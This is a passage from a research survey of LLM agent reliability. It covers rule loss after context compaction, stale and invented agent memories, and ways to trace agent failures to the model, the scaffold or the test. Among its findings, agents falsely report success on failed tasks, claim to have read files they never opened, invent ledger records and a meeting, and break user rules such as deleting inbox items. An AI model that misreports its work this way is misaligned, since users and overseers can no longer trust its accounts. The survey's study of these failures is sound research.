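Pinning works much better. The scaffold stores the rules separately and adds them to the context word for word after every compaction, so the model that writes the summary can't drop them. In Chen's tests, this brought violations back to zero for all seven models and took about 47 tokens. Pinning did not make the agents overcautious. With the rule pinned, they completed 99 per cent of permitted requests, such as an email to a colleague, compared with 90 per cent when it was somewhere in the full history. Rules that a developer puts in the system prompt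 already have this protection. In a separate check, compaction did not increase violations of a rule in the system prompt, but violations rose by 50 percentage points when the same rule came in a user's message.

Users give instructions during the conversation, so the scaffold first has to identify them. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting instruction to a list. The list contained 90 to 95 per cent of the constraints. To test the effect on behaviour, they asked another model to choose between two actions, only one of which complied. It chose the compliant action about 54 per cent of the time after ordinary compaction, close to chance, and 93 to 96 per cent of the time with the list.

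With the uncompacted history in the prompt, the figure was only 59 to 71 per cent. The list did better, probably because it put the constraint right before the question instead of up to 100,000 tokens earlier, where models often overlook it.

Pinning protects only what the scaffold recognises as a rule. Chen notes that his method works only on rules that can be quoted, which excludes anything the user merely implied. In the main test of the list, the constraints were introduced by the phrase "For the rest of this session", and the small model was instructed to discard doubtful cases. A customer who writes "run it by me, would you?" may mean this booking or every booking, and the list could easily miss her instruction. It would also miss a rule the agent read in a company document, because it covers only the user's messages.

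The list has no step for removing entries either. If the customer later tells the agent to stop asking, the old instruction stays on the list, and the agent has to work out which of the two applies.

An agent can break a rule even when the rule is in its context and up to date, as the 13 inbox deletions after a reminder show. Where a mistake would be serious, the developer can put the check in the tool, so that `cancel_reservation` does not run until the customer has confirmed. That check works whether or not the rule is still in the agent's context.

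## Stored memories that are out of date or were never true, 2026

Early tests of agent memory, such as LoCoMo, mostly measured whether a system could recall a fact from an old conversation. An agent can pass such a test and still act on a fact that is no longer true. In 2026 researchers began to test whether agents detect that a memory is out of date. Agents often don't, and an outdated memory can make them perform worse than they would with no memory.

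### Changes that nobody announces

People often reveal a change only indirectly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day. Months later the user says, "I broke my leg while playing basketball yesterday", and asks how to recover. The messages don't contradict each other, but an assistant planning the user's commute for the coming week should no longer suggest cycling.

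Chao and colleagues used language models to write 400 such scenarios, had experts review them, and placed each scenario's two messages among up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation. In some scenarios both messages concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, a change in one fact makes another out of date, as the broken leg rules out cycling. A language model judged the answers to three questions per scenario.

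| Correct answers (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, knock-on change | GPT-5.4, same fact | GPT-5.4, knock-on change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user still cycle to work? | 92 | 69 | 35 | 9 |
| Since the user cycles every day, can you write a maintenance plan? | 30 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Can you suggest a commute for this week? | 71 | 55 | 29 | 17 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the existing systems, with an average of 55.2 per cent. It usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it directly, but accepted the same fact when a request was based on it. Some of these requests are debatable. One involves bike maintenance while the owner's leg heals, but the bike would still need maintenance during that time. Another treats a scorpion in the user's boot as a sign that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user might be on holiday.

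Five memory systems scored between 5.1 and 17.8 per cent. They all ran on GPT-4o mini, an old model that scored 8.7 per cent by itself, so the memory systems only partly explain the low scores. LightMem did best. When the new message arrived, its search found the old record in 60.5 per cent of cases, but the system marked only 3.3 per cent of those records as needing an update. The old and new versions then both stayed in the store.

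### Repeating a call that used to work

Agents also remember how to use their tools. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested what happens when a tool changes without warning. One run, with an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, went like this:

1. The user asks for a calendar event with two participants. The agent puts them in a field called `attendees`, and the calendar stores the event correctly.
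2. The calendar renames the field `guests`. It sends no notice, but the tool definition in the agent's prompt now lists `guests`.
3. The user asks for another event, a security review with Grace and Erin.
4. The agent writes `attendees` again. The calendar ignores the unknown field and replies that it has accepted the call.
5. The agent tells the user that it has scheduled the event, which has no participants.

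Without the earlier task, the same agent used `guests` and succeeded.

The researchers built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. Some changes renamed a field or a value. Others kept the same numbers but changed what they meant, so that priority 1 went from highest to lowest. Real services have the same kind of inconsistency. The to-do app Todoist treats priority 1 as the highest in one part of its interface and priority 4 as the highest in another.

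Agents attempted each final task with no earlier task, after an earlier task on the same version of the service (valid experience), and after one on the other version (out-of-date experience). An earlier task counted only if the agent had completed it correctly. Six models ran 12,624 episodes in all, and software compared the stored result with the request.

| Success on the final task (%) | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
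|---|---|---|---|
| **Incomplete documentation:** a number changes its meaning | 63 | 100 | 23 |
| **Complete documentation:** a field or value changes, and the tool definition shows it | 100 | 100 | 49 |
| A field or value changes, and only the documentation shows it | 100 | 100 | 26 |
| A number changes its meaning, and only the documentation shows it | 88 | 100 | 42 |

Incomplete documentation gave the range of a number without its meaning, such as "priority is an integer from 1 to 4". In the earlier task, the user had explained which number meant the highest priority. Agents without that experience had to guess, and agents with out-of-date experience always used the old meaning on their first attempt. The 23 per cent that succeeded corrected themselves afterwards. A careful person might well have made the same first attempt, since nothing they could read contradicted the user's explanation.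 The failures with complete documentation are harder to excuse because the agents could have found the answer with one search or already had it in the prompt.

With complete documentation, 348 runs with out-of-date experience failed, and in 347 of them the agent reported that it had done the task. With incomplete documentation, agents reported success in 92 per cent of the failed runs. These agents had made a real call and received a reply that looked like success, unlike the agents that claimed to have read files they had never opened.

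### Fewer look-ups, and what brought them back

Agents without experience searched the documentation before their first change in every run where only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70 per cent of runs where the meaning of a number had changed. Agents with experience, whether valid or out of date, did so in at most 6 per cent of runs. One agent built on GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the tool's definition no longer listed a field and used the field anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

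Reading back the stored result almost always revealed the error. With typed tool definitions (those that specify the form of each argument), 97 runs repeated the old usage and then read back the result, and 94 of them recovered. Another 184 runs repeated the old usage without reading back the result, and 183 of them failed.

Out-of-date experience lowered success wherever the agent stored it. Compared with valid experience, the loss was 53 percentage points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, 27 with a memory file, 20 with notes retrieved by search, and 30 with a script that the agent had saved for reuse. More practice on the old version lowered success further, from 46 per cent after one earlier task to 33 per cent after three and 26 per cent after ten.

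Xu and colleagues then tried several remedies on agents with out-of-date experience.

| Remedy | Success, complete documentation (%) | Model calls per task | Success, incomplete documentation (%) | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 4.0 | 23 | 4.8 |
| A version number and a notice of the update | 50 | 3.9 | – | – |
| An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation first | 29 | 4.0 | – | – |
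| The same instruction next to the request | 99 | 3.7 | 25 | 5.1 |
| An instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91 | 6.5 | 69 | 10.6 |
| The service returns the stored record after every change | 79 | 4.6 | – | – |

Placing the instruction in the system prompt backfired. Agents followed it in 98 per cent of the earlier tasks but only 4 per cent of the final ones, perhaps because they had already read the documentation once. Placing it next to the request worked almost perfectly, provided the documentation contained the answer.

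Reading back the result was the only remedy that helped much in both settings, but it took more than twice as many model calls as agents with valid experience needed (2.9 and 3.1). Routine checking would probably add fewer calls than this suggests, because only agents with out-of-date experience were given the instruction. Their extra calls include finding and fixing the error, while an agent whose first attempt was right would need only the check.

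Agents also copied checks from their history. When the researchers wrote the history of the earlier task themselves and included a step that read back the result, agents with out-of-date experience succeeded 88 per cent of the time. They succeeded 58 per cent of the time when the researchers left out that step, and 46 per cent when the history came from the agent's own earlier task. Studies that give agents hand-written histories may therefore miss much of the problem.

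The six models are mostly small or open-weight, so the leading commercial models may do better. Results also varied widely among the six. With complete documentation and typed tool definitions, Qwen3.8-Flash read back every result and succeeded in all its runs with out-of-date experience, while MiniMax-M3 read none back and succeeded in 5 per cent. The researchers registered their predictions in advance for most of the conditions with complete documentation, but not for those with incomplete documentation, which produced the drop from 63 to 23 per cent.

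### When memory is worse than none

These results don't mean that agents should work without memory. Suppose a share $h$ of the tools an agent remembers has changed. With incomplete documentation, its expected success is

$$1.00\,(1-h) + 0.23\,h = 1 - 0.77\,h,$$

which is above the 0.63 for agents without experience as long as $h$ is below about 0.48. Memory therefore raises the success rate unless nearly half the tools have changed. With complete documentation there is less to gain, because agents without experience already succeed nearly every time, and memory mainly saves them look-ups.

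Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, simulated the extreme case, in which everything the agent has learned is reversed. The agent has to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks, and the right choices change partway through. During the reversal, an agent with an append-only memory, which keeps every record, succeeded 21.0 per cent of the time, compared with 30.9 per cent for an agent with no memory.

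A fixed program, not a language model, chose the actions in this experiment. It therefore shows what happens to an agent that follows stale records, but not how often a real model would follow them. Zhou and colleagues express the condition for harm as

$$\xi\,\eta > b,$$

where $\xi$ is the chance that the memory returns a stale record, $\eta$ is the chance that the agent follows it, and $b$ is the benefit of the records that are still correct. If a stale record comes up 80 per cent of the time and the agent follows it half the time, the memory does harm unless its correct records add more than 40 percentage points. Xu and colleagues' agents followed the old usage far more often than that. Even when the tool definition showed the change, 69 per cent of first attempts repeated the old call.

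Memory helped more in *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026). The test gives 28 tools meaningless names, such as `fn_x9`, so the agent has to find out by trial what each one does. Between tasks, seven of the names move to different tools. A call is outdated if it uses a name in its old sense. Some agents also kept structured notes about the tools and updated them as they worked.

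| | Outdated calls per task, without notes → with notes | Episodes completed (%), without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 → 2.05 | 25 → 40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 → 0.44 | 90 → 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.75 → 2.77 | 90 → 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 → 2.76 | 35 → 60 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more outdated calls with notes but still completed more episodes. Each completion figure is based on only 20 episodes, so the changes for the two Gemini models amount to one or two episodes. The agents without notes still had their history in the context window, so the comparison is between organised and unorganised memory. Notes may also have helped because the agent can usually detect an outdated call in this test, which returns an error or another tool's output. In *Experience Rot*, by contrast, the calendar accepted the wrong call without returning an error.

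An agent can even use outdated notes to find the new names. The seven names move in a ring, so each tool takes another's old name. Suppose the agent calls the file reader's old name and gets the network test instead. It can then look up the network test's old name in its notes and call that, which reveals another tool that has moved. Repeating this step leads it to the file reader after at most six extra calls, compared with about 14 if it tries names at random. Toh and colleagues found that even Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5, which completed nearly all the episodes with moving names, did not consistently use this method.

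The case for memory is simpler when the tools stay the same. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), lessons from earlier tasks raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 68.1 to 73.2 per cent. After every 20 tasks, a model merged, revised or removed some of the lessons.

### Records that were never true

An agent can also store something that never happened, as when Claudius's notes described a meeting with security staff that had not taken place. Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents*, found such records in tests of keeping accounts. In these tests, the agent reads messages about who paid for what, mixed with unrelated chat, and then works out who owes whom.

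In one ledger, the agent recorded that Alice had paid €15 for Bob's sandwich, although the word "sandwich" appears nowhere in the test's data. In another, it entered the same €18 twice, once as "drinks" and once as "beers at the pub". It also merged museum payments of €45 and €48 into one.

The agent handled the vast majority of messages correctly, and Shutova and colleagues say that invented memories are rare in normal use. They become more common over hundreds of consecutive updates. If each update independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of adding a false record, only about 29 per cent of ledgers would have no false records after 250 updates. One false payment usually makes the final settlement wrong.

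On the 15 longest accounting problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 16 per cent using text files as memory, while Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored zero. These scores don't show how often the stronger models invent records, because a model that skips a payment fails the problem just as one that invents a record does. The close reading of transcripts mainly covered the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

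An invented record can be harder to detect than a stale one because new information may never contradict it. The scaffold could require every record to point to the message it came from. A simple search would have exposed the invented sandwich entry, but not the duplicated drinks, since both drinks entries describe a real payment.

### Expiry, overwriting and retirement

Developers have three main ways to deal with old records. Expiry removes records after a set time, overwriting replaces an old value with a new one, and retirement takes a contradicted record out of ordinary searches but keeps it in an archive. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of all three. The table's column for changed facts comes from an existing test in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered the questions.

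| Method | Right tool after the reversal (%) | Right answer about changed facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 21.0 | 58.3 |
| Favour recent records | About 21 | 51.0 |
| Overwrite | 21.0 | 89.0 |
| Retire contradicted records | 95.0 | 89.0 |

A memory's age is a poor guide to whether it is true, although deleting memories after a set time is easy to build. A customer's birthday never changes, but a departure time can be wrong within the hour. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) describes stores that delete old entries regardless of how much they matter to the user, but keep newer obsolete facts alongside their replacements. Favouring recent records is a milder approach, but it did not help in either of Zhou and colleagues' tests. Expiry makes more sense for temporary facts, such as a broken leg or a hotel booking.

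The case for overwriting outdated memories is that models have trouble choosing between two versions of a fact. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly when the prompt contained the current value without the obsolete one, but only 33 when it contained both. The newer Qwen3 got nine wrong when the prompt contained both. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) provisionally recommends overwriting for facts that people revise, such as addresses and schedules.

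Overwriting memory can also erase useful information. *AMBER* (2026) studied web agents that rewrite their memory as they go. Five steps after an error message appeared, it was still in memory in only 0.8 per cent of runs. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to their memory. Append-only memory is therefore better for remembering errors, though worse for facts that change.

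The system also has to find the old record before it can overwrite it. In *StaleBench* (2026), a model edits or deletes old entries as new ones arrive. With GLM-4.6 as the editor, 98.0 per cent of answers were correct. When the new entries used shortened names, the search often missed the old entry, and accuracy fell to 81.3 per cent.

Overwriting failed in Zhou and colleagues' tool test for a different reason. Their system stored only successful choices, so the old record stayed in place until the agent happened to succeed with another tool. Their retirement method also learns from failures. It counts how often later evidence has supported a record ($s$) and contradicted it ($f$), and estimates the chance that the record is still valid as

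$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

The system retires the record if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. A record with ten confirmations would need 25 contradictions to fall that far, so another rule uses only recent outcomes and can retire it much sooner.

This works when the system can tell that two records are about the same thing. The test supplied clear labels for that, but real conversations often don't. A user's move from Bali to Montreal, for example, also changes who the user's neighbours are. In one of Shutova and colleagues' runs, the agent had marked two people in Bali and one in Montreal simply as neighbours. After the move it updated only the address, so it later counted all three as neighbours in Montreal. When a hint led the agent to list neighbours under each city, changing the address was enough.

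Chao and colleagues built a system that looks for such knock-on effects whenever it stores a new memory. It raised GPT-4o mini's average on their test from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent, mostly because the agent stopped accepting outdated assumptions. On requests such as the commute plan, the agent scored only 32 per cent when both messages concerned the same fact and 43 per cent for knock-on changes, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores. The researchers designed both the test and the system, so the gain may be smaller on other tests.

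A system can also retire too many records. *PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated record may still be correct about the past. The airline's customer no longer lives in Boston, but the agent may need her old address to trace a refund from last year. *MEMOIR* (2026) guards against hasty deletion by asking a model to argue for keeping the old entry before the system removes it.

An agent needs contradicting evidence to retire a stored memory, and a tool that changes silently may not provide any. After the failed calendar call, the agent's memory would contain two apparent successes with `attendees`, so the old record would look better supported. The agent would have to read the event back to discover that the participants were missing.

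## Tracing a failure to the model, the scaffold or the test, 2025–2026

A failed run usually doesn't show what went wrong. The mistake may come many steps before its effects, and several later steps may have offered a chance to catch it. Researchers have agreed more easily on the broad kinds of failure than on the cause of a particular one.

### One wrong number, three explanations

Suppose the airline asks an agent for a report on its Boston–Denver route in March. The report should include the number of passengers who flew and leave out cancelled bookings.

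- **Step 3.** The agent copies the March bookings into a working table but forgets to remove the cancelled ones.
- **Steps 4 to 19.** It writes other parts of the report, which don't use the table.
- **Step 20.** The scaffold compacts the history. The summary reads "March bookings table ready" and omits the instruction about cancellations.
- **Step 26.** The agent counts 5,200 passengers in the table. Its prompt also shows that the flights had only 4,000 seats, but it doesn't compare the two numbers.
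- **Step 27.** The agent reports 5,200 passengers. The test expects 3,900 and marks the run as failed.

One reader blames step 3, because a correct table would have given the right count. Another blames step 20, because an agent that still had the instruction might have checked the table before using it. A third blames step 26, because the agent had enough information there to see that its answer was impossible. Each has a good case, since correcting any of the three steps could have prevented the failure.

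A developer who blames step 3 or step 26 might use a better model, while one who blames step 20 might change the scaffold. No tool returned an error, so the developer can't tell from the record where to start.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent forgets to exclude deleted records from an early table and every later analysis reuses that table.

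### Sorting failures into kinds

A shared list of categories could at least help readers describe failures in the same way. The best-known list is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. It covers systems in which several agents work on one task, and it has 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

- system design, such as disobeying the task, repeating steps or losing the conversation history
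- misalignment between agents, such as ignoring what another agent contributed
- verification, such as stopping too early or not checking the result.

Cemri and colleagues studied seven systems on more than 200 tasks. In an older breakdown that Albayaydh and colleagues cite, about 42 per cent of failures fell into the first group, 37 per cent into the second and 21 per cent into the third.

MAST would not settle the dispute about the passenger count, because all three readers could find a label for their view: disobeying the task at step 3, losing history at step 20 or failing to check the result at step 26. Its group names also suggest causes that nobody has tested. MAST classes disobeying the task as a system design problem, but the slip at step 3 could just as well be the model's fault.

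To find out whether people apply such categories consistently, researchers have several readers label the same runs. Simple agreement can be misleading. If two readers each label 80 per cent of runs "planning" and the rest "memory", they will agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68 per cent, even if they assign the labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

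Here $p_o$ is the share of runs on which the readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If these two readers agree on 84 per cent of runs, kappa is $(0.84 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68) = 0.5$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Three people who labelled 15 runs with MAST reached a kappa of 0.88, which is high but comes from very few runs. Agreement also doesn't show that the labels are right, since people following the same instructions can make the same mistake.

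Wang and colleagues developed a different list for single agents on long tasks. It has seven categories: changes in the environment, misread instructions, false assumptions, planning errors, accumulated errors, memory limits and "catastrophic forgetting". Catastrophic forgetting usually means that a model loses abilities during training, but here it means that the agent ignores an instruction still in its context. If the instruction has dropped out of the context, the failure counts as a memory limit.

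Researchers tested variants of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on more than 700 web, command-line, database and robot tasks, which they made longer in stages. Success fell sharply beyond a certain task length, which differed between the four areas.

Two experts independently labelled 40 of the failed runs and reached a kappa of 0.61. They would have agreed on about two runs in three if each run had one label and all seven categories were equally common, but a run could have several labels. A language model that labelled 40 failed runs reached a kappa of 0.84 with one human reader. This was better agreement than the two experts had with each other, but another expert might have disputed many of the model's labels.

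In the model's labels, 72.5 per cent of failures come from problems that arise during a run, such as planning errors, and 27.5 per cent from limits in the agent's design. Wang and colleagues conclude that better models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. The labels can't show this, because the "design" group mixes false assumptions, which may come from the model, with memory limits, which may come from the scaffold. A direct test would keep the tasks fixed and change either the model or the scaffold. The paper also gives the same figure, more than 3,100, for all runs and for failed runs, so it is unclear how many failures the percentages cover.

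### Do the categories carry over?

Later studies have applied MAST to new systems, with mixed results. One of three case studies of failure in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) fits no single MAST category. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some of their failures have no counterpart in MAST, such as never discovering that another agent could have done the job. Lost conversation history, which is a MAST category, doesn't occur among these agents because they share no history.

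Researchers need to read more runs when their categories are finer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific types. Random samples of 50 runs contained every broad and narrower category but, on average, only 81 per cent of the specific types. Samples of 2,000 runs contained an average of 99 per cent. Misreading a tool's output was among the rarest types, so a check on 40 runs provides little evidence of whether readers can recognise it.

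Albayaydh and colleagues, who are at the University of Oxford, tried to combine the existing lists. They collected more than 60 named categories from their 27 papers and grouped them into six clusters:

1. wrong or malformed tool calls
2. plans that fail to meet several requirements at once
3. decline over long runs
4. poor coordination between agents
5. unsafe actions, including those that attackers cause
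6. tests that don't measure what they claim to measure.

The sixth cluster allows for the possibility that the agent did nothing wrong, which a list of agent errors can't do. Albayaydh and colleagues are somewhat reassured by the overlap between their clusters and the categories in earlier papers. But they built the clusters from those categories, so some overlap was inevitable.

Some of the review's progress figures are out of date, though its clusters don't depend on them. It reports that leading agents succeed less than 10 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person more than four hours, but METR has since put Claude Mythos Preview's 50 per cent horizon at 16 hours or more. The review's figure of 50 to 60 per cent for the best coding agents on SWE-bench Verified is also old.

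### Finding the step that ruined the run

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tried to replace the three readers' opinions with a definition. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0.$$

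If a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the cause. In the airline example, that is step 3.

The rule gives a single answer, but it favours early mistakes. Zhang and colleagues specify that the later steps are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in any run decisive, even one the agent would probably have noticed and repaired. A more useful measure might be how much the success rate rises when the agent is rerun several times from the corrected step. The experts in this study judged the mistakes by reading the logs, without rerunning the agent.

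Three experts labelled 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, and they settled these cases by discussion.

The researchers then tested three ways for GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and the decisive step. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it thought contained the mistake. The table shows the results when GPT-4o was not given the right answer to the original task. Software had assembled all but one of the systems, and people had designed that one.

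| Correct (%) | Agent, automatic systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, automatic systems | Step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 53.4 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 26.0 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 36.2 | 16.6 | 6.9 |

All three methods were worse than random guessing at finding the step in the automatic systems, whose logs had at most ten steps. Zhang and colleagues' headline results are 53.5 per cent for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step, averaged over both kinds of system and over runs with and without the right answer. Random guessing would average 20.6 per cent for the agent and 11.6 per cent for the step, so only the agent result is clearly better.

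The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many runs. In the hand-built system, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures. A developer could therefore learn which part of a system to improve first, even if many individual attributions were wrong.

These results are dated, since GPT-4o is an old model. GPT-6 Astra's success at comparing agents' reports with the record suggests that newer models read logs much better, though finding a false claim is easier than deciding which of several mistakes mattered most.

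In October 2026, *Ask Your Advisor* used MAST to label failed runs and reported 87.5 per cent exact agreement on the main type of failure. For comparison, it cites the original validation of MAST's automatic labelling, which had 94 per cent accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 against experts. The 87.5 per cent is not corrected for chance, so it would be less impressive if most failures were of one type. Identifying the type of failure is also easier than finding the step where it occurred.

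*MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models can disagree about why the same run failed. But the models it compared saw only the final response and the correct answer. Nobody could tell which of the airline agent's steps was at fault just from its response, "5,200", and the correct answer, "3,900".

### Blaming the model's training

Experiments that change one part of an agent and keep the rest fixed give better evidence about causes than labels do. The most direct example for training is Yin and colleagues' comparison of two copies of a small model. The copy trained to reason before each tool call invented tools far more often. Another proposed cause in training is that accuracy scores reward guessing, but no experiment of this kind has tested it yet.

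Changing how long a model reasons, without retraining it, has had less consistent effects. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, in a total of 21,730 runs. More reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The abstract says more reasoning reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 comparisons include ties.

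The model and the scaffold can be hard to separate. In the airline example, the scaffold triggered the compaction at step 20, but a model wrote the summary. Chen's experiment with different pairs of models showed that a summary by one model can lead another to break a rule. A developer could fix this by choosing a better model for summaries or by having the scaffold keep the rules separately.

### Blaming the scaffold

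Kapoor and colleagues also ran the same models with different scaffolds. On a test of reproducing scientific results, a scaffold built for the task beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a set of software repairs, the specialised scaffold won 11 of 12. Each comparison used the same model, so these differences came from the scaffold.

On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use and OpenAI models with one called SeeAct. When the better scaffold depends on the model, it makes little sense to ask what share of the failures each caused. If model A succeeds 60 per cent of the time with one scaffold and 40 per cent with the other, and model B does the reverse, both models average 50 per cent and so do both scaffolds, so the difference comes entirely from how they are paired.

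Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this effect in a larger set of the leaderboard's results, with 29,923 runs and 13 scaffolds. They calculated how reliably a test ranks models when it uses $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

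The term $\sigma_M^2$ measures lasting differences between models. The other terms measure how much a model's advantage depends on the task ($\sigma_{IM}^2$) and on the scaffold ($\sigma_{MA}^2$), and how much variation remains ($\sigma_e^2$). Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain $n_i$. If $\sigma_M^2$ and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ are both 1 and the test uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed $1/(1 + 0.5)$, or about 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks.

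The nine tests ranked fixed pairs of model and scaffold very reliably, with values from 0.94 to 0.99. For ranking models alone, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. The web-browsing test had the lowest value, 0.148, and an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised it only to 0.153.

Across all nine tests, Hardy and colleagues found a probability of about 50 per cent that overall performance varied more between scaffolds than between models, so the data could not show which varied more. For success on individual tasks, the probability was 84 per cent. Changing the scaffold can therefore fix some failures and cause others while the total score stays the same. These estimates are rough because each test used only two or three scaffolds. They also describe differences between scores and do not identify the cause of any one failure.

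A scaffold can also make up for a weakness in the model. On TravelPlanner, a test of planning trips with many requirements, GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan 0.6 per cent of the time, and a later reasoning model did so about 10 per cent of the time. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, adding software that checks plans against the requirements raised the best result to about 65 per cent. Such software can easily check travel budgets and dates, but many other requirements are harder to check.

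### Blaming the test

Kapoor and colleagues had a language model examine 1,634 transcripts from three of their tests. In roughly 40 per cent of the failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its surroundings, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. On two of the tests, the agent broke an explicit instruction in its final answer in more than 60 per cent of the failed tasks. Neither figure is a measure of what caused the failures, because an agent may get past a browser crash and then fail for another reason, and a single run can include both an obstacle and a broken instruction.

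Rescoring existing runs with a corrected test gives clearer evidence, because the agent's work stays the same. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a reanalysis of SWE-bench that discounted successes due to leaked solutions or weak checks, which cut one agent's success rate from about 12.5 to 4 per cent. The original scoring had counted some failures as successes, so correcting a test can lower an agent's score as well as raise it.

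Kapoor and colleagues found another inflated result from a scaffold that came with τ-bench. The scaffold's worked examples included actual test cases. The researchers discovered this only by reading the logs after they had paid for the runs, and they had to discard the scores.

Tests can also penalise reasonable behaviour. In the airline example, the expected answer of 3,900 includes every uncancelled booking, even if the passenger never turned up. An agent that excluded no-shows as well as cancellations would count more accurately how many people flew, but it would fail the test.

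Kapoor and colleagues found that agents received conflicting instructions on AssistantBench, a test of web research. The test required a blank answer if an agent could not find the information, but the scaffold required an answer, marked as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models therefore explained in the answer field why they were abstaining, and the test scored the explanation as a wrong answer.
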